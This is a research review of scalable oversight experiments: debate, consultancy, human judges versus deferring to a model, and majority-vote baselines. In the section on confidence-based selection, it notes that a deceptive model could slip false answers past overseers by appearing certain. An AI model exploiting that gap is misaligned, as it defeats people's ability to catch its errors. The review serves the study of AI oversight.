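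These experiments do not test Roger's proposal, because nobody trained the advisers to convince the judge. In the online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger asked for an experiment that would train an adviser this way and then check whether it still defends the answer it believes. Kenton and colleagues replied that they score the judge's verdict because an adviser would receive that verdict as feedback in training.

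### Which part of debate helps

In a debate, unlike in assigned consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, can compare the two directly, and sees each side respond to the other. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two arms. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates a case for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither adviser has seen the other's case.

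Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing too readily with a lone adviser. Before this training, it had sided with the adviser 72% of the time. They tested smaller models as advisers on 433 QuALITY questions:

| Arm | What it adds to the row above | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | – | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for the other answer | 72% |
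| Double consultancy | Direct comparison of the two cases | 75% |
| Debate | Replies to the other side | 77% |

To see why averaging helps, suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 80% after hearing a case for it, and gives the false answer 60% after hearing a case for that. In assigned consultancy, this judge always sides with the adviser and scores 50%. But the second session leaves the true answer with 40%, so its average across the two sessions is 60% and the combined verdict is correct. The judge could tell the good argument from the bad one, but this ability didn't show in the single-adviser score.

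The accuracy gap between debate and assigned consultancy is 9 points, and 7 of them remain when the advisers never respond to each other. The other 2 may not come from rebuttal either, because Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters to win debates and the consultants to persuade without an opponent. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no room for replies. The 433 questions are also too few to measure a 2-point gap precisely, since each accuracy figure has a 95% interval of roughly ±4 points.

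This fits the human results of Parrish and colleagues, in which quotations helped and rebuttals did not. It is some evidence against the original argument for debate, which relies on opponents exposing each other's lies. Rebuttal could still matter during training, or on questions that a few quotations cannot settle. The fully trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training on debates, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points. Training consultants to persuade produced no such gain.

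Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, moved the comparison to programming and logic puzzles, where the judge can see the whole problem. Their baseline was open consultancy, in which one model proposes and defends a solution and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In the debate arm, a critic also says whether it agrees with the solution before the judge decides.

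Elasky and colleagues added opening-only arms, which remove everything after the first statements. In opening-only consultancy, the judge sees the solution without the speeches defending it, so comparing this arm with full consultancy isolates the effect of advocacy. In opening-only debate, the judge also sees the critic's first assessment. Comparing the two opening-only arms isolates the effect of one independent critique, and comparing opening-only debate with full debate isolates the effect of the rebuttals.

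Debate beat open consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems, so the gain came from the critic's opening. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not bring consultancy up to the level of debate, so the extra computation alone does not explain debate's advantage.

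Those 7 to 16 points are in macro-F1, not accuracy. Macro-F1 is the simple average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of those verdicts that were right and the share of solutions deserving that verdict that received it. If 75% of solutions are correct and a judge approves them all, accuracy is 75%. F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is only 0.43. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, which accuracy can reward.

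Earlier in 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had found that debate brought no meaningful improvement over a matched consultancy baseline with weaker models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems and concluded, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that debate helps once the judge is capable enough. All the judges in these studies and in Arnesen and colleagues' work were AI models. Carro and colleagues found that people and weaker models respond differently to debate, which is a reason to repeat the opening-only and double-consultancy arms with people.

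### Scoring the adviser's incentive

Each baseline so far changes what debate has to beat, but still uses the judge's performance as the outcome. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure for choosing a way to train AI systems. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the adviser picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Since current models mostly tell the truth, OpenTrust would score higher than any protocol that relies on a weak judge, even though it provides no oversight. By contrast, they consider assigned consultancy too weak a baseline to be informative, because beating it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

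They propose to measure how much better an adviser does by defending the truth. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log *p*⊤ − log *p*⊥,

where *p*⊤ is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the adviser argues for it, and *p*⊥ is the probability the judge gives the false answer when the adviser argues for that. The two come from separate runs and need not add up to 1. With the probabilities of 80% and 60% from the averaging example, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. An adviser would earn more by telling the truth, even though the judge would believe it either way.

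A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is zero. This holds whether the adviser is right 50%, 75% or 99% of the time, so the measure does not depend on who chooses the answer. In a debate between identical advisers who write at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side counts as the adviser, so *p*⊥ equals 1 − *p*⊤ and the measure is equivalent to a score for the judge.

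In a small demonstration, five AI advisers argued about 100 school mathematics problems before a weaker model acting as judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reported the results using Brier scores instead of the logarithms, which makes the measure equal to 2(*p*⊤ − *p*⊥), with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. An adviser whose only task was to match the judge's unaided opinion scored 1.24. On these problems, which the judge could often solve, debate therefore looks far better than consultancy but only slightly better than leaving the judge alone.

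The logarithmic version of the measure depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a judge who gives 4% and 3% produces the same 0.29 as one who gives 80% and 60%, even though the first judge barely believes the adviser in either case. The measure also describes an incentive and does not show how many final answers will be right, which matters to anyone who has to act on them. An honest but mistaken adviser can mislead a judge even under a protocol that rewards truth on average. Reporting *p*⊤ and *p*⊥ separately would avoid some of these problems, and researchers who run assigned consultancy already have the data.

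### Advisers who argue badly for wrong answers

Assigned consultancy and the agent score difference both require an adviser that can make a good case for a wrong answer. GPT-4 may not have met this requirement in Michael and colleagues' study. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognize.

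A later project at NYU, which *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes, ended because of this problem. The researchers wanted a larger gap in expertise than access to a story provides, so they asked people who could not program what a piece of code would output. In each of two pilots, five judges took part in ten debates and ten assigned consultancies:

| | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
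| Easier questions, GPT-4-Turbo as adviser | 8 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
| Harder questions, Claude 3 Opus as adviser | 8 of 10 correct | 9 of 10 correct |

One question was about a function that counts sentences beginning with "I", applied to the text "Hello world". The adviser had to defend the wrong answer, 1, and said that the text met the condition through an abstract, conceptual logic. The judge had no programming experience but could tell that this was evasive. Claude 3 Opus often refused to argue for answers it knew to be wrong, or switched sides. It did this less often on harder questions, but on those it also made mistakes when defending the right answer.

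The pilots are far too small to show that consultancy beats debate. Across both, judges were right in 19 of 20 consultancies and 16 of 20 debates, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The researchers had included consultancy partly as a check on the experiment, expecting low accuracy if the advisers could exploit the judges' ignorance. Because accuracy was high, they concluded that the setting was not a valid model of overseeing a system that can deceive its judges, and they did not count the result against debate.

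That reasoning is sound, but applying it after seeing both arms is risky. A team that drops the settings where consultancy does well and publishes those where it does badly will tend to find that debate wins. The check is safer if the team fixes it in advance and bases it on the advisers alone. For example, the team could require that wrong advice fool judges at least 30% of the time in a pilot without debates, then run the main comparison on new questions and report the result whichever method wins.

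## Can a judge do better than accepting the model's answer?

In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, judges who questioned a model scored 71%, 4 points below what they would have scored by accepting every answer. In the second, judges spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online and did no better than the same 75% baseline. Both groups caught some of the model's errors but rejected too many of its right answers to beat the baseline. The share of right answers that judges can reject and still beat it depends on how often the model is right.

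### How good a judge has to be

Take questions with two possible answers, and let *p* be the share the model gets right. The judge keeps a share *a* of the model's right answers and corrects a share *b* of its wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the judge's accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Deference scores *p*. The judge therefore does better only if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *p*(1 − *a*), meaning that the errors corrected outnumber the right answers lost. Rearranging gives

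*b*/(1 − *a*) > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left side is how many times more often the judge rejects a wrong answer than a right one. The right side is the odds that the model is right, and it climbs steeply as models improve:

| Model accuracy | Required ratio | Right answers to keep if the judge corrects half the errors | Right answers to keep if the judge corrects every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 83.3% | 66.7% |
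| 90% | 9 | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| 95% | 19 | 97.4% | 94.7% |

These percentages only match deference, so the judge has to do slightly better to beat it. If the model is right 95% of the time, a judge who rejects 6% of its right answers will be less accurate than one who always defers, even if they catch every error.

A judge is more accurate than one who always accepts the model's answer if more than half of their rejections are correct. This is fairly easy to achieve when the model is often wrong, but when the model is right 95% of the time, a judge needs strong evidence against an answer before rejecting it is more likely to be right than wrong.

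The condition counts both kinds of mistake equally. If missing an error is *c* times as bad as rejecting a right answer, the required ratio is divided by *c*. At 95% accuracy and *c* = 10, it falls from 19 to 1.9. A developer who accepts lower accuracy to catch more errors should therefore state *c*.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive more general conditions that also account for what the person believed before seeing the AI's answer. This separates a judge who never knew the answer from one who had it right but switched after seeing the AI's. In seven clinical case studies, they found what they call a dominance trap, in which a large advantage for the AI can discourage people from correcting it. If that holds for oversight, *b* may fall as the required ratio rises.

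### Questioning the model

For the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers. The researchers had recorded GPT-3.5's answers beforehand and chose the questions so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four.

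Judges gave a first answer alone, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and they could not look anything up. Their instructions included the questioning tactics that workers in Bowman and colleagues' study had found useful. Judges took a median of about seven minutes per question.

The researchers had predicted that judges would beat the model. The counts show why the judges did not. The 192 judges gave 768 final answers, and the model's recorded answer was wrong in 192 of these cases. Judges were right in 72 of those cases, so *b* is 37.5%. Their overall score of 71% means about 545 right answers, which leaves about 473 for the 576 cases where the model was right, so *a* is about 82%.

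| | Model right (576 cases) | Model wrong (192 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' right answers | about 473 | 72 | about 545 |
| Right answers under deference | 576 | 0 | 576 |

The ratio *b*/(1 − *a*) is about 2.1, below the 3 required to beat deference. Judges departed from the recorded answer about 175 times. In doing so they corrected 72 errors (41% of departures) and rejected about 103 right answers, a net loss of 31 answers, or 4 percentage points of accuracy.

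The judges could tell right from wrong answers to some extent, since they rejected wrong ones about twice as often as right ones. With the same *a* and *b*, they would have been more accurate than any model that was right less than about 68% of the time.

These figures probably misstate how often judges overruled the model, because GPT-3.5 did not always repeat its recorded answer. When Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations, they found 20 in which the model had argued for the right answer all along, so the judges had not corrected it. In 40 others, judges drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from what the model told them, or both. The remaining 12 included slips, lucky guesses and one person who asked an outside source. The model may also have argued for the wrong answer on questions it had earlier got right, and a judge who believed it would then be counted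 as rejecting a right answer.

Before the conversation, half of the judges also read an argument by the model for each answer, which resembles a one-turn debate. These judges scored 73% and the others 69%, and the planned test found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved (p = .43). Only the 69% was significantly below the model's 75%, but this doesn't show that the arguments helped. The published intervals imply a 95% interval of about −2 to +10 points for the difference between the two groups' scores, so a useful benefit is still possible.

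An exploratory analysis was more encouraging. When the model was wrong, judges who had read both arguments were right more often than the others (p < .001). If the groups were equal in size, a p-value that small implies a gap of at least roughly 23 percentage points, or 22 of the 96 answers in each group where the model was wrong. Since these judges were right on only about 15 more answers overall, they would also have been wrong on a few more answers than the others when the model was right, though too few for a test to detect.

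The gain on wrong answers deserves a follow-up. It would remain significant after correction for dozens of comparisons, and Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern when AI judges heard an opponent argue against the adviser's chosen answer. But the gain, though large, applied to only a quarter of the questions, so judges still did no better overall than they would have by always accepting the model's answer.

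The experiment also tested a financial incentive. Half of the judges knew they would earn £6 if an AI that imitated their questioning gained at least 10 points on similar questions. The incentive made no detectable difference to their accuracy, and nobody earned the bonus.

### Researching the answers online

Seven minutes with a chatbot is a weak test of what people can do, so the second experiment gave them more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 UK freelancers on Upwork who had done a short version of the task reliably. Each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks and was paid at least $840. The questions again covered law, surgery and Lojban. The researchers had reworded existing questions so that a search would not turn up the answer directly.

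For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and revised their estimates. Next they researched the question for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, without using other chatbots, and gave final estimates. Everyone saw the same GPT-4 answers, so the model could not change its answer in conversation. Those answers were right on 36 of the 48 questions.

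Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For example, one item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single verb, *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each.

The guided group scored 73% and the control group 74% (p = .19). The 95% interval for the guidelines' effect runs from about −3 to +1 points, which rules out the roughly 8-point improvement the study was designed to detect, at least for these guidelines and questions. This null result is therefore more informative than the one for opposing arguments. One planned secondary analysis suggested slight harm, because the guided group's confidence in the right answers grew less than the control group's (p = .010).

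Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored exactly 75% without doing any research. Together, the participants spent up to about 1,700 hours on research and on average scored no higher.

For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions in GPT-4's guidelines would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority. The guided group moved less towards GPT-4's answer than the control group when the answer was right, but just as far when it was wrong, so the guidelines made people more doubtful only of correct answers.

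### More confident in wrong answers

Participants in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before, including the wrong answers. Many wrote in their notes that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

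A judge who looks for a mistake and doesn't find one can reasonably become more confident in the answer. But a judge who weighs the evidence correctly should still, on average, become less confident in the wrong answers. Suppose a judge gives each answer a 75% chance of being right, and research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and, misleadingly, for 10% of right ones. Finding nothing should raise the judge's confidence to 82%, and finding a contradiction should lower it to 43%. Average confidence in the wrong answers then falls from 75% to 66%.

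The participants' confidence rose, so something went wrong, but the cause could have been that they overestimated their own research rather than confirmation bias. Suppose the same judge's research exposes only 10% of wrong answers, but the judge still believes that it exposes 40%. Average confidence in wrong answers then rises to 78%, even though the judge has not favoured any of the evidence. Such an overestimate is plausible for a layperson who has 20 minutes to settle a point of evidence law. GPT-4 may also have erred on questions where the easiest sources to find are misleading, and those sources would have misled an unbiased reader too.

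An experiment could separate these explanations by having some people research the question before they see the model's answer. If confidence in wrong answers grows only among people who saw the answer first, the order is the cause. If both groups end up equally wrong, the more likely cause is the sources or the readers' lack of expertise.

Hiding the model's answer could reduce confirmation bias but would not help people who cannot recognise a mistake when they read about it. Hiding it may also be impractical, because overseers will often know or guess what a capable model would say. Recchia and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers testing other protocols, such as debate, consider showing judges the model's answer first to see whether the protocol still works.

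### Ten people without the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same 48 questions without AI help. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had read GPT-4's answers. The 95% interval for the unaided average runs from about 64% to 82%, which is too wide to conclude that the answers were useless. They might have raised scores by 10 points or lowered them by 8.

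The researchers did not randomly assign people to this group or include it in their registered plan. Its ten members may have differed from the other 106 people in skill or motivation, and a larger group recruited in the same way would have had the same problem.

Scores in this group varied widely. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, was 12 points, compared with 4 in the control group. Two of the ten people got 43 and 42 questions right, more than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others got 24 and 28, fewer than almost all of the 106.

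If all 116 people had come from the same population and GPT-4's answers had no effect, the two highest scorers would both have been among these ten less than 1% of the time. This calculation is exploratory, because it tests a pattern already seen in the data. Still, deference would narrow the spread of scores, because everyone who accepts all the answers scores exactly 75%. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, leaving the average unchanged.

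If so, an oversight team might gain more from finding the strong researchers and withholding the model's answer from them than from improving the guidelines. Two people are far too few to establish this, and testing it would require a randomly assigned arm without AI. Training GPT-4o on 72 of the two top scorers' recorded searches, in an attempt to pass on their skill, did not make the model more accurate.

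### Why right and wrong answers need separate scores

A judge's overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right, which the experimenters set. If a study reports *a* and *b* separately, readers can estimate how the same judges would do with a model of different accuracy. With *a* at 82% and *b* at 37.5%, the judges who questioned GPT-3.5 would score about 64% with a model that is right 60% of the time, but only about 78% with one that is right 90% of the time, where they would do better to accept every answer. These estimates are rough at best, since a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

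Separate scores also show how a judge beats deference, as in Shi and colleagues' comparison of unaided raters with raters who worked through Gemini's subtasks. Gemini by itself was right on 63.4% of items, so beating it required a ratio of about 1.7. From the published shares, the raters' results work out as follows, where a correction means replacing Gemini's wrong answer with the right one:

| | Right answers kept | Errors corrected | Ratio | Overall accuracy |
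|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 78% | 36% | 1.6 | 62.5% |
| Raters with subtasks | 89% | 22% | 2.0 | 64.5% |

The assisted raters scored about 1 point higher than Gemini, a margin that may be due to chance, and the unaided raters scored about 1 point lower. The assisted raters' lead over the unaided raters comes entirely from agreeing with Gemini more often when it was right.

Judges can also score well on measures of confidence by deferring to the model. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, judges who had not read the opposing arguments had better Brier scores than those who had (p = .006). The judges who had not read the arguments tended to defer confidently to a model that was usually right, which improves the average score but makes errors harder to catch.

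To report separate scores, researchers have to record which answer the judge saw, and they need enough wrong answers from the model. In the first experiment, the 95% interval for *b* is about ±7 points, compared with ±3 for *a*, because the model was wrong in only a quarter of the cases.

### Studies in which people beat the model

Recchia and colleagues write that their null results apply only to the simple protocols and settings they tested, and are little guide to the promise of scalable oversight in general. They did not test debates with several turns, all their questions had two possible answers, and expert judges might be less prone to the bias they observed. They also cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. As of the March 2026 conference version of their paper, they knew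 of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a frontier model.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a way to do better than accepting the model's answer. The team, at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. It judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several Prolific raters. To beat the fact-checker across the whole set, people would have needed a ratio of about 7.

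Instead, the researchers asked raters only about the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on 60.5% of these, which lowers the required ratio to about 1.5. The raters' majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Using the majority verdict for these sentences and the fact-checker's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3% (p = .012).

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of assistance on the uncertain sentences. The best showed raters the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict. With this evidence, individual raters corrected 64.0% of the fact-checker's wrong verdicts and overturned 20.7% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3.1. Using the majority verdict of these raters brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

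This result is mostly due to the choice of sentences. A ratio of 3.1 is well above the 1.5 needed on the uncertain sentences, but it would have been far too low on the full set. Even the judges who questioned GPT-3.5, with a ratio of 2.1, would have done well enough on the uncertain sentences.

The results for the other kinds of assistance are consistent with the earlier results. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict accepted more of its correct verdicts, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong (p < .001). Raters who saw a case for each verdict, as in a one-turn debate, did no better or worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only the evidence did significantly better than those who saw two opposing cases (p = .003) or only the verdict and its confidence (p = .043). The last comparison is close to the missing result, an improvement over open consultancy,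 although an adviser in open consultancy would also give its reasons.

The size of the gain warrants caution for two reasons. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they report accuracy, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new sentences, though a range of other thresholds also beat the fact-checker. The evidence also stopped helping in a later round, after the raters had become more practised and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, seeing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no assistance (p = .004).

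Other positive results concern different questions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people working with a language model managed stock better than either did alone, with an average score of 0.534 compared with 0.484 for the better of the two. But they made decisions with the model's help and did not judge whether its answers were right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. That comparison does not show whether they would have done better than by simply accepting the model's answer.

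Dividing the work by confidence had succeeded before, and Shi and colleagues tried it on a broader set of safety tasks. Someone who always knew whether to trust the raters or Sonnet, their main model, would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

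Selecting answers by confidence also means that people see only the ones the model is unsure about, so they can't correct its confident mistakes. A deceptive model could get a false answer past its overseers just by appearing certain.

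## Majority answers and model self-consistency as baselines

Recchia and colleagues' judges failed to reach a 75% baseline that came from asking GPT-3.5 each question once. Someone who questions a model for seven minutes sees its answer many times, and GPT-3.5 sometimes argued for a different answer when asked again. A person with no skill at judging arguments could have asked it five times and taken the most common answer, but nobody knows how well that would have worked.

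Any protocol that uses several judges or many model calls needs a majority-vote baseline, because voting alone often raises accuracy. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters were right on average 69.3% of the time on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. When raters saw the AI's evidence, their majority verdict was right 84.5% of the time, about 15 points higher. About 9 of those points came from voting rather than from the evidence, because the raters who saw the evidence were individually right 75.1% of the time.

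A fair baseline takes the most common answer from the same number of judges or model calls as the protocol uses, working without it.

### What a vote can add

Suppose five judges each have a 60% chance of being right on every two-choice question, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68.3%.

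Now suppose that the judges are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. They still average 60%, but the five-vote majority scores 99.1% on the easy half and 16.3% on the hard half, or 57.7% overall. More votes make this worse:

| Number of votes | 60% on every question | 90% on half, 30% on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 57.7% |
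| 15 | 78.7% | 52.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 50% |

A majority vote amplifies whatever the voters lean towards on each question. With enough votes, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Researchers therefore cannot work out a vote's accuracy from the voters' average accuracy, and must collect the votes to measure it.

Shared misconceptions, like hard questions, make a majority vote less accurate. If all five judges always give the same answer, the vote is only as accurate as a single judge, at 60%.

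The benefit of voting also depends on the number of possible answers. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over four other options, the right answer is still the most common one, and a vote over many samples will select it. On a two-choice question, a model that is right 40% of the time gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, so the vote will select the wrong answer. Voting should therefore help most on problems with many possible wrong answers, such as arithmetic, and less on the two-choice questions common in oversight studies.

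### Running self-consistency as a baseline

Self-consistency applies majority voting to a single model's answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model reason through a question many times and kept the most frequent final answer. In one of their problems, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The model's default answer for the distance between the stops was 40 miles, because it didn't subtract the last 15. Two of the sampled solutions used different steps and both reached the correct answer of 25 miles.

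With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, the gain was only 1.7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 samples usually produce most of the benefit.

A majority vote helps only if the samples differ. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and near zero the samples are mostly the same. Wang and colleagues used values of 0.5 to 0.7. The exact choice may not matter much. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared samples at one temperature with samples spread between 0.5 and 1.0, and the results differed by less than half a point. Still, researchers should fix the temperature in advance or choose it on separate questions, since picking the best setting on the test questions would make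 the baseline look too strong.

An odd number of votes cannot tie on a two-choice question, but five votes can split 2–2–1 when there are more options. Breaking ties at random favours no answer. Jain and colleagues instead counted a tie among raters as a verdict of "inaccurate", which raises or lowers the raters' score depending on how many of the tied sentences are inaccurate.

Matching the cost is harder. A model that takes part in a discussion has to read the other participants' messages as well as write its own, so counting answers understates what a discussion uses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, counts tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If *K* copies of a model answer *T* times each and read one another's latest answers before every revision, the discussion costs as much as

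*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent samples, where *r* is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes. For five copies answering three times each, with *r* at one half, *k* is 35. A vote with only 15 samples would match the number of answers but use less than half the computation.

A majority vote doesn't always have to use exactly the same resources as the protocol it is compared with. If a protocol loses to a vote that uses fewer resources, the extra resources weren't justified. But to show that a protocol adds something beyond computation, researchers need a vote that uses at least as many resources. With human judges, the main cost is usually paid time, so a fair baseline for one person spending 20 minutes on a protocol might be four people spending five minutes each and voting.

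### How much of multi-agent debate is voting

The best-known comparison of voting with discussion is *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). It studied multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A vote on their final answers then decides the group's answer. Unlike the debates in oversight studies, this procedure has no judge, and no copy has to defend an assigned answer.

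Choi and colleagues ran it with five agents on seven benchmarks of 100 to 300 questions each, covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense question, and which of two texts is more helpful or harmless. Their baseline was a vote on the five answers that the agents gave before any discussion. These are average accuracies over the seven benchmarks, with every agent seeing all the others' answers:

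| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote before discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Averaged over both models, two rounds of debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single agent. Voting on the debaters' first answers, without any discussion, scored 7.6 points higher than a single agent and took much less computation. The gain therefore came from voting, and the discussion reduced it by 3.1 points.

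The 3.1-point average gap depends heavily on arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% with a vote and 76% after debate. Without that benchmark, the gap shrinks to about 1.2 points. The vote did better on seven of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, debate did better on six, and they tied on one. The results are therefore good evidence that this kind of debate doesn't reliably improve on a vote, but weaker evidence that it does harm. In smaller tests with Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4, voting and debate also scored within about a point of each other.

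Choi and colleagues also found that how a program extracts the final answer can change whether debate or majority voting scores higher. On the word problems, debate scored 75% and the vote 67% with the extraction rules of an earlier study. When the agents had to state their answers in a fixed format, the vote scored 94% and debate 89%. Some of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to debate may have come from errors in extracting answers.

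They explain their results by modeling each agent as an urn of balls, from which it draws one at random to give its answer. Suppose six of the ten balls in an agent's urn stand for the right answer, so the agent is right 60% of the time. It then hears five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. If the other agents are identical, an average of three of the five answers are right, which brings the urn to an average of nine right balls out of 15, still 60%. In this model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Discussion may therefore move the belief up or down on any one question, but does not improve it on average.

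In this model, discussion could also make the final vote worse. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If discussion leaves each agent's accuracy at 60% but brings them all to the same answer, the vote is right 60% of the time.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a sound argument adds one ball to the urn, just as a bad one does. Debate is supposed to work because sound arguments carry more weight. The theorem describes what happens without that mechanism and cannot establish whether the mechanism is absent. Choi and colleagues confirmed that the proof's assumption matters by testing an artificial rule that used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. The rule raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds of debate from 50% to 68%. A version that works without the answer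 key, in which agents sometimes adopted the majority's answer, raised Qwen's average to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain majority vote.

Their measurements only partly fit the urn model. The agents' average accuracy stays fairly flat from round to round on most benchmarks, but the published figures appear to start after the first exchange. At that point, Qwen agents averaged 54% on arithmetic, compared with 81% for single runs, so the first exchange seems to have lowered their accuracy considerably, which the model doesn't predict.

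### Replies and later tests

Several replies keep the urn model but let agents favour the correct answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the correct answer rises on average if agents attach confidence scores that track correctness, and that more varied initial answers improve the odds before discussion begins. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets the same average rise by training models to criticise what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat the initial vote under other assumptions. The theorems don't contradict each other, so experiments are needed to find out which assumptions real models satisfy.

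Ferreira and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 23 openly available models. In each debate, three agents answered three times each, and the baseline was a majority vote of nine independent samples. On four tasks with clear answers, single agents averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, so a vote with equal computation would have had about 30 samples.

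In this experiment, agents switched from wrong to right answers during debate more often than the reverse, and teams of different models overturned 64% of the wrong majorities they started with. Nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy in a subset of these mixed teams from 84.6% to 87.2%. Yet across all 80 teams of three models, a vote of nine samples from the same models beat debate by about 1 point. Ferreira and colleagues also discovered that some transcripts were longer than some models could read. Before they fixed this, debate appeared to lose to the vote by 1.8 points in their main comparison.

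Other results from 2026 are slightly more favorable to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared both methods under the same computing limit and found debate slightly ahead on average, though losses offset many of its wins. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found larger gains where the right answer was already among the agents' first proposals. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared against a baseline that sampled the model repeatedly.

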